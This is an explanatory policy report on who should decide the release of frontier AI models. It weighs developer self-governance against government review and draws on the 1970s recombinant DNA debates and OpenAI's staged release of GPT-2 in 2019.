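# Who governs the release of frontier AI: developers' own rules, their limits, and the alternatives

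## Who decides on release, and the arguments for and against leaving it to developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Only a handful of companies can build one. The company or group that trains a model is its developer, or its producer when contrasted with the people the model affects. Release means any step that lets people outside the developer use or study the model, from giving a few partners access to letting anyone download it.

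Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to release their frontier models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and includes the laboratories' voluntary commitments because they are the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems. Since the summer of 2026, the US government has also been involved in release decisions, using criteria it has not published. Legislators, researchers and the companies' own staff now disagree about whether developers should keep the decision, share it or lose it.

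The frontier is hard to define in law because it keeps moving. Legislators want a test that developers can apply before training starts, and the most popular one is based on the amount of computation used. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats such thresholds as only a first filter, since computation is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and capability is a rough proxy for risk.

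### From internal use to open weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed the generative AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 on a gradient from fully closed to fully open. The main options look like this:

| Option | What people outside can do | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | Everything |
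| Hosted access | Type requests into a website or app | Filters, monitoring, withdrawal |
| Access through a programming interface | Build products on the model, sometimes adapt it | Usage limits, monitoring, withdrawal |
| Open weights | Download the model's numerical parameters, run them, change them | Nothing, once copies are out |
| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and code | Nothing, once copies are out |

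A developer can restrict access by limiting hosted or programming access to organisations that it, or a government, has approved. It can also stage the release, moving along the table in steps, each wider than the last, with time to look for harm in between. Staged release depends on security. In 2022 Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion first, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

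Solaiman describes the release decision as a tension between sharing power and containing risk. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model thoroughly and keep a few rich companies from controlling it, but they also let anyone remove the safety controls.

The top row of the table matters because a rule that takes effect only at release doesn't cover anything that happens in the months before. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to appear there first. AI researchers are a company's scarcest staff, so it has a strong reason to use a new model for AI research. It also has a reason to keep quiet about the results while rivals are close.

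### Who can hold the decision

Arrangements for governing release range from self-governance to external governance. Under self-governance, developers, alone or together, write, apply and enforce the rules on their own conduct. They usually do this through a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the developer promises to apply. An industry can go further and fund a self-regulatory organisation, which makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public regulator. Under co-regulation, a public authority sets the duties and industry helps write or apply the detailed rules. Governance becomes external when someone the developer does not control writes the rules, checks compliance or can stop a release. Any of these arrangements can include an external auditor, an outside organisation that tests a model or checks whether a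 developer's controls work.

Real arrangements can be hard to classify. By May 2026 all five major American developers had voluntarily agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June an executive order directed officials to devise a framework giving the government up to thirty days with a model before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, found that the process had no legal basis and rested only on official pressure and the companies' likely judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

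### The case for developers

Developers know the most about their own models. They have the training records, have seen the models fail in tests, and employ most of the specialists who could test them further. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, opposes leaving safety judgments to companies, but her figures show how large the companies' advantage is. She reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

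But developers may know their models well without knowing how those models will affect the world. Solaiman grants that developers probably understand their systems best, but adds that assessing the knock-on effects requires expertise from many fields, which one organisation rarely has. Outsiders can also learn about a model. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased systems. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators lack the expertise to write detailed tests but can still judge whether a company's practices are adequate. If that is right, developers' knowledge is a good reason to give them a large part in drafting the rules, but a much weaker reason to give them the final say.

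Developers can also act before anyone is hurt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept its model Mythos from general release in spring 2026 because of its skill at hacking. In November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No law required the delay. Hatheway objects that a regime that depends on who is chief executive "is not a safety regime". The public hears when a company holds back, but has no count of the times a company considered it and went ahead.

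Another argument for leaving release to developers is that they can act faster than legislatures. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI is advancing at a lightning pace while policy, and legislation above all, "moves very slowly". A company can rewrite its safety framework in the week it discovers a new danger, though it can loosen the framework just as quickly. Schuett and colleagues accept that detailed legal rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking, but they argue that a legislature can enact a principle ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") and leave the testing protocol to a regulator or to industry, under close oversight, adding firmer rules as knowledge improves. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei asked in the same essay for mandatory testing for the gravest risks, so he does not treat slow legislation as a reason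 for self-governance.

External control also has weaknesses, which strengthen the case for leaving release to developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed American framework that would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory, and found that developers could release their models anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI's staff keeping up. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, objects to licensing on broader grounds in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that a single agency could cover every risk of a general-purpose technology, expects both the industry and its opponents to pressure it, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power. But he also thinks a laissez-faire approach is unlikely to work.

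### Toy example 1: harm that falls on others

Much of the case against leaving release to developers starts from what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Suppose a release earns the developer 50 and carries a 1% chance of damage worth 8,000, which is an expected harm of 80. The developer owns 2,000, and no court can make it pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is 20. It expects to gain 30, so it releases. Other people bear the remaining 60 of expected harm, and taking everyone together, the release has an expected net loss of 30.

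This company has judged the odds correctly, but it does not bear the cost of most of the harm. A stricter liability law would not change that, because the company cannot pay. Schuett and colleagues likewise note that the costs of harm might exceed what real developers could pay to the people harmed.

The example so far leaves out the users. If they gain 45 from the release beyond what they pay, the total becomes 50 + 45 − 80 = 15, and the developer's selfish decision to release is also the right one for society. Now suppose a less profitable model would earn the developer 15 and benefit users by 100, while the harm is still 80 and the developer's share of it is still 20. The developer would lose 5 by releasing the model (15 − 20 = −5), so it keeps the model back, and society forgoes a net gain of 15 + 100 − 80 = 35.

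Let r be the developer's earnings, d its share of the expected harm, B the benefit to users and e the harm to everyone else. The developer releases when r − d is positive, but release is worthwhile overall when r − d + B − e is positive. A developer therefore releases too much when e is large and withholds too much when B is large, and anyone who wants to correct its decisions needs to estimate both. Regulators' incentives are also distorted when the public will blame them for the harm from a release but not credit them for the benefits.

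### Competition, self-judgment and authority

A developer that delays a release loses customers, investors and staff if its rivals do not delay as well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People inside the companies see it similarly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

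Optimists reply that companies can compete on safety too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and says that Anthropic set out to start a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but doubts that the trade-off is worth it. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which spurs its rivals to go faster, and that its "top" is still far too low.

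Amodei wrote in September that the risks called for a slower pace as well as more spending on safety, and by November he wanted legislation. This is a notable admission from the main advocate of the race to the top, but a sceptic can read it as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. An established company may welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made that charge against Anthropic in 2025. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. The employees' statement is harder to explain this way, because its signatories work for rival companies. American laboratories and officials also fear that slowing down alone would hand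 the lead to China, and that concern applies to a national law almost as much as to a voluntary pause.

Another objection is that developers evaluate their own models. Hatheway compares them with drug companies, which must run clinical trials within a framework set by a public agency. Defenders can answer that outside reviewers are hardly neutral, because many depend on the companies for computing power and government reviewers answer to politicians. Ball proposes a network of private organisations that would inspect the biggest developers and check whether their safety claims are accurate. This would provide outside checks without giving the inspectors power to block a release. It works only if the inspectors have access, and Hatheway points out that the companies largely control the data and computing power an audit needs.

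The last objection is that nobody authorised developers to choose risks for the public, and it would stand even if they had perfect knowledge and no rivals. Schuett and colleagues hold that democratic governments ought to have a say because frontier models will probably transform society. Yet firms routinely launch products without asking voters, and a market economy relies on people who try things that most others think worthless. Armstrong (2016) makes this defence in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* but limits its scope. He argues that trial and error works well where institutions catch the errors, but poorly for rare disasters, lightly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories.

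Government control does not automatically confer authority either. De Mooy distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits and accountability, from merely reserving the discretion to decide. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the unpublished American rules while open-source developers were largely left out. Those developers had no more say over the framework than they would have had over a rule the large companies wrote for themselves.

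### Toy example 2: six developers, one mistake

When several developers decide separately, a harmful release becomes more likely, even if they all mean well. Suppose that six developers each hold a model whose release would do more harm than good. All six care only about the common good and test carefully, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all six judge correctly is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 47%. It would be 10% with one developer and about 65% with ten.

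Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is positive. If each agent has probability p of wrongly acting, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Even if the average estimate is excellent, the action happens whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive. An agent who understands this should act only if its estimate exceeds zero by a margin that grows with the number of others who could act. The problem is milder when someone can reverse the action, so it is worst for open weights.

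Real developers are unlikely to err independently, since they hire from the same pool and use similar tests. If their errors coincided perfectly, either all six would go wrong or none would, and the chance of a release would fall from 47% to 10%. If each developer's 10% chance of error included a 5% chance of a blind spot that all six share, with the rest independent, the chance of a release would be about 31%.

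Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also weaken the best remedy, which is to require agreement before release. If the six agree to release only when at least four of them think it safe, and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong release drops from 47% to roughly 0.1%. If their errors are perfectly correlated, it stays at 10%, because all six make the same mistake. An outside reviewer with different methods and incentives is therefore most useful when errors are correlated.

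Correlation is also different from bias. If commercial pressure made every developer more optimistic, raising each one's chance of error to 20% but leaving the errors independent, the chance of at least one release would rise to 74%. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) noted that shared optimism can cause even a lone agent to err, a separate problem from the curse.

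The same arithmetic also counts against excessive caution. If six reviewers can each veto a beneficial release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, they will block it 47% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse. They also admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* develops this point with examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who pressed his colleagues to wash their hands. It concludes that advocates of holding back should argue from specific harms instead of a general rule of deference. This is fair advice for frontier models, because a 10% error rate is an assumption until someone has tested the model in question.

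The result of a vote depends on who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents able to act, two of them in favour, and millions of affected people, nearly all against. A vote among the three would approve the action. It would also exclude anyone who could have built the capability but chose not to because they thought it a bad idea, which biases the vote towards action. The 2013 version of the paper adds that helping a powerful group to coordinate may just make it more powerful.

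### Three senses of inclusiveness

Inclusiveness covers three separate things: how much say affected people have in a rule, how far they can contest decisions made under it, and how far they share in access to the technology.

Voice lets people say what they want before someone decides, while contestation lets them challenge the decision with a chance of changing it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, take the idea of contestation from the political theorists Robert Dahl and Philip Pettit. Dahl defines contestability as the degree to which those in power face real opposition. Pettit defines it as the possibility of using institutions such as courts and ombudsmen to challenge decisions that fail to follow the public's interests.

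Pettit's wider ideal is non-domination. In Rost's summary, this means that nobody should have uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, and the test is whether the people affected can in practice challenge, review and override its use. A developer that has made every release decision wisely still dominates the public if nobody could have stopped it from deciding badly. The complaint about authority concerns this unchecked power, so a good record does not answer it.

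Cohen and Suzor argue that panels run by companies do not amount to contestation, because the company picks the participants and the agenda, often limits the questions to narrow features of a product, and can reject the recommendations. They say real contestability requires that people can organise, that the public has independent sources of information, and that the company does not hold all the powers to make, apply and judge the rules. The right amount of challenge varies with the system and its use, and they do not want every decision open to every objector.

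Access means who can use or study the model. Open weights give many people access but can still fail on voice and contestation, since a developer may publish them without consulting the people whom misuse would harm, and no appeal can reverse the release. A company-run panel offers voice but not contestation. A licensing agency whose refusals anyone can challenge in court offers contestation, but may still limit access to twenty approved corporations. Anyone who calls a release rule inclusive therefore needs to specify whether they mean access, voice or contestation.

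### Five questions for each case

Five questions bring these arguments down to particular cases, from the gene-splicing rules of the 1970s to the White House accord of September 2026:

1. Who writes the rule?
2. Who checks whether developers follow it?
3. Who can stop a release?
4. Who has a voice before the decision?
5. Who can appeal afterwards, and to whom?

Different people often write the release rules, check compliance, and have the power to stop a release. A developer may write its own rule and submit to an outside check, but the checker may have no power to stop the release. Access is not a separate question here because the release decision determines who gets the model and on what terms.

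## Gene splicing in the 1970s: scientists' rules and a citizens' board

The case that advocates of scientific self-governance cite most often began in 1974, when molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments. They had recently learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. They copied it by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether an altered strain could escape and spread disease. In October 2026, as AI executives were calling for a slowdown, *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (Fountain, 2026) presented the biologists as having solved a similar collective action problem. But a government agency had helped them, and the residents of one city soon reopened the debate over the experiments.

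### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. A microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 researchers at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers of gene splicing, and the Academy put Berg in charge. Fredrickson (1991), who recounts this history in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, when it issued its rules.

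The next year Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself. The eleven signers also asked the NIH for an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. Several of them were doing this kind of research, and the group admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

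Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That can only be true of open research, because the Soviet Union carried on gene splicing in a secret biological weapons programme.

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg made the final decisions on whom to invite. About 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries came, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. A few worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric. The organisers also invited four lawyers and sixteen journalists. The journalists had to agree to file no stories until the meeting ended.

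The organisers limited the agenda to safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), notes that they left out the genetic alteration of humans and possible abuses of the research. The meeting's admirers agree that this was deliberate. One of the four non-scientists, who brought many of the meeting's leaders back together 25 years later, reports in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they thought it had succeeded only because the questions were so narrow. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation and a longer pause. Participants received copies on the third day but never formally discussed it.

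That evening the lawyers described what courts and regulators might do to a laboratory that caused harm. One of them, Alexander Capron, recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that they warned the scientists that less informed and less sympathetic outsiders would step in if the scientists didn't take the lead. Fredrickson thinks the session made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement. The organising committee drafted a statement overnight, and the participants approved it by show of hands just before lunch, with four or five against. One of the opponents, Stanley Cohen, who had signed the 1974 letter, said he could not support something without seeing the wording.

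### Matching containment to risk

The final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) rests on two principles. Researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
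| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Joining DNA from species that do not normally swap genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened host bacteria | Copying random pieces of mammal DNA |
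| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested hosts | Making the more virulent human pathogens resistant to further drugs |

Some experiments remained off limits at any level, including copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

Besides the physical barriers, Berg and colleagues relied on bacteria and carriers of DNA that researchers had altered so that they could barely multiply outside the laboratory. They expected these biological barriers to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. An altered organism that escaped would probably die. AI developers have no comparable protection once they publish a model's weights.

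The scheme resembles a modern AI safety framework. The scientists conceded that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted to start with strict standards and adjust them as knowledge improved. This mostly worked. In 1977 specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen, and the NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978.

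The rules became binding through research grants. The day after the meeting, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. University biohazard committees checked the work, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. A company spending its own money did not have to comply. In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to find ways to extend the guidelines to every sector.

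Kennedy's more basic complaint was that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, although the issues went far beyond their technical competence. He commended them for thinking about the consequences of their work, but thought they were making public policy in private. The organisers could point to the journalists at the meeting and to the public review of the NIH's draft guidelines. But the journalists could publish only after the vote, and nobody at the meeting represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

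### Cambridge decides for itself

In 1976 those neighbours got a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a recombinant DNA laboratory. A local weekly ran an exposé, and the city council held a hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines, and another on 7 July. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes overflow audiences at both. Harvard scientists testified about the benefits. The Harvard Crimson lists the biologist George Wald among the opponents, along with several members of Science for the People who taught at Harvard or MIT. At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 to impose a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

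The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members. In his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he says he considered a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists. The dispute had begun among scientists, so he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who were still undecided, and residents were worried about the experiments being controlled by people with an interest in them.

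He appointed nine residents instead. The city's health commissioner chaired the group, and the other members included a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a businessman and former mayor, a former councillor and a public health nurse. The Harvard Crimson reported that Sullivan called them laymen. None was a molecular biologist, but one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases.

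The board's task was to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, call for laboratory plans, take questions from residents and request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT. The city also asked both universities to let the health commissioner attend those committees' meetings. The board could only advise, and the council kept the power to stop the research.

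Sullivan gave the members two months, but they took until January 1977. They questioned scientists from both camps and recommended that P3 work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. The council wrote the recommendations into law the next month. Cambridge required the biohazard committees to include representatives of laboratory technicians, the people most exposed to an accident, and made safety training compulsory, according to the National Library of Medicine. A standing citizens' committee then took over oversight. Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* that three members of the original board came to advise the new committee that December.

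Wald had opposed the research and Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department, had supported it, yet both praised the board to The Harvard Crimson. Their agreement is good evidence that lay people can handle a technical dispute when they have time and can question experts who disagree. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) also credits the city's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry and proposes citizens' assemblies on AI in town halls. The rules evidently did not drive the industry away, but Harvard and MIT would have drawn companies to Cambridge anyway. The board also had two advantages that a local AI panel would lack. It started from detailed national guidelines, and the laboratory stood on land the city governed, whereas residents can use a model trained elsewhere over the internet.

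### Public members, but no federal commission

Other cities and states took up the issue. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed after biologists lobbied him. Some scientists wanted a federal law that would override local ones, because otherwise researchers might face a different standard in every town.

Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories. The commission could have revoked licences and fined violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The bill looked likely to pass for a while, but it failed in a House committee. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) attributes the failure partly to a feud between two chairmen, so trust in scientists was not the only reason.

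The revised guidelines of 1978 gave the public seats on the existing committees. Public members took about a third of the places on the NIH's national advisory committee. On each local biosafety committee, at least two members, and no less than a fifth of the total, had to come from outside the institution. The other members could still outvote them, and each institution appointed its own local committee. The guidelines gave neighbours no formal right of appeal, so people who disliked a decision went to court or to their city council.

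### Was it a success?

In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos, the historian who led the planning of Asilomar's fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, described three competing accounts of the original conference: a model of responsible self-governance, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

Michael Rogers, who covered the meeting for *Rolling Stone* and admires it, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (2023) that there has been no genetic engineering disaster since. But if the dangers were as small as later research suggested, there might have been no disaster even without the rules. A stronger argument for success is that competing scientists stopped work when asked, resumed it within months and accepted burdensome precautions until they had better evidence.

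Some participants came to regret the moratorium. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called it "a silly emotional response". By 1977 Berg was telling a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and democracy, argued in *Science* in 2025 (in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society) that self-regulation of this kind may win the public's acquiescence for a time but eventually breeds distrust. Blue and Hogan (2024) find the same faults in the Asilomar AI principles, which also came from an invitation-only conference. The years of protest after 1975 fit Hurlbut's argument, although a more open meeting might have provoked protests too.

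### What frontier AI lacks

The biggest difference between gene splicing in the 1970s and frontier AI is who funds the research. The NIH could enforce its rules because researchers depended on public grants. Rogers adds that the guidelines also influenced companies, which relied on federally funded science for new ideas. Private investors fund frontier AI, so no government agency has the same leverage over its developers.

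Commercial pressure was also weak at first. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the technique had no practical application yet, and Genentech, the pioneering gene-splicing company, opened only the following year. Scientists who paused their work risked losing credit for a discovery, but not customers or investors.

The third condition was a small field. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that "a very tiny number of people" did such work in 1975, so it could be kept under control. Rogers counts hundreds of AI companies, but only a handful can build a frontier model. AI is therefore closer to the biologists' situation in this respect than he suggests, although competition still makes it hard for those few companies to agree.

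Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* sets a stricter test for AI, based on a 2024 agreement among scientists not to create "mirror life". These organisms would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, and immune systems might have no defence against them. The column gives five reasons why scientists have kept to the agreement: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money was involved, the community was small, no state had staked its competitive position on the work, and the pioneers were willing to give it up. It concludes that AI meets none of these conditions.

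But restraint may not need all five. The biologists of 1975 disagreed sharply about the danger and still kept to the pause, though they were giving up much less, since most expected to resume work under safeguards. The pioneers' attitude has also shifted in AI. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) observes that scientists used to raise the alarm about new techniques and technology magnates now do. It cites the calls by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk to slow down, though they have not offered to abandon their work.

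A promise also needs someone to enforce it. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the 1975 statement, in which scientists bound themselves to rules that the NIH could adopt, with the 27 "entreaties" from the anniversary meeting. Each entreaty needed support from only 10% of participants and bound nobody. The AI employees' statement of July 2026 is closer to an entreaty, because its signers did not promise to stop work themselves.

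## GPT-2 and the proposal for a release review board

OpenAI cited biotechnology as a field with long experience of debating what to publish when it withheld the full GPT-2 language model in February 2019. But OpenAI made its decision alone, whereas the biologists of 1974 had asked their whole field to pause, and a public agency had made their rules conditions for funding. Over the next three years, OpenAI and others tried to develop shared rules, and in May 2022 four scholars proposed a board to review which outside researchers should get access to a developer's models.

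### A release in four stages

OpenAI trained its GPT-2 model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. It therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

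OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". In February it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It announced the staged release in May, when it published the second model.

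| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models with research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A tool for detecting the model's text |

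Before the May release, OpenAI weighed how easily people could produce coherent text with each size of GPT-2, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as capable as the second size, so withholding that size would have achieved little.

### What the outside studies found

OpenAI gave the larger models to selected partners before releasing them to the public. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people would believe GPT-2's news articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the model's samples, as a propagandist might, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

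The Cornell team later asked people to score the models' credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. That is a sensible way to estimate the extra harm from one more release, but it treats the earlier releases as an acceptable baseline. If a developer compares each model only with its last one, many small increases in harm can add up to a large one.

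Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and showed that it could then produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism. The study established that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had done so.

Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. In August it estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text in November, which is still too low. If machines wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. At 99.9% accuracy, about ten flags in eleven would be right.

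By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. A single release with nothing to compare it to cannot show whether the model was never very dangerous, the delay helped, or people misused it without anyone noticing.

### Students copy the model

Several other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that publishes AI models and tools, decided not to release the large GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar model that wrote news articles. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model.

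Later that month two master's students at Brown University trained a copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. Neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to copy, and that if they could copy it, many others could too. They also thought publishing the model would help people defend against it, since large language models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text.

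Connor Leahy also built a copy but decided not to release it, and he acknowledged in *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than the original. His restraint and Hugging Face's could not keep a full-sized model from the public once the Brown students decided to release theirs. Bostrom and colleagues describe this situation in their work on the unilateralist's curse, except that here the students may well have been right. Their model had been public for more than two months when OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

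OpenAI's decision therefore gained about six months. Copying later became much cheaper. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. A developer that withholds a model needs a plan for using the time it gains, because a rival or a pair of students may soon publish an equivalent.

### The argument over GPT-2

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in The Gradient by Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang, argued for publishing GPT-2. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know that photographs can be altered are harder to fool, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout. Zhang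 therefore wanted as many people as possible to learn what GPT-2 could do. He also doubted that its text was good enough to misuse, pointing to a sample story in which a unicorn has four horns. He thought OpenAI should commit to a release date if it still wanted a delay.

*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, defended the decision. It answered the comparison with photo editing by pointing out that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument is also stronger for a single fake photograph than for spam, which can succeed even if most recipients are sceptical.

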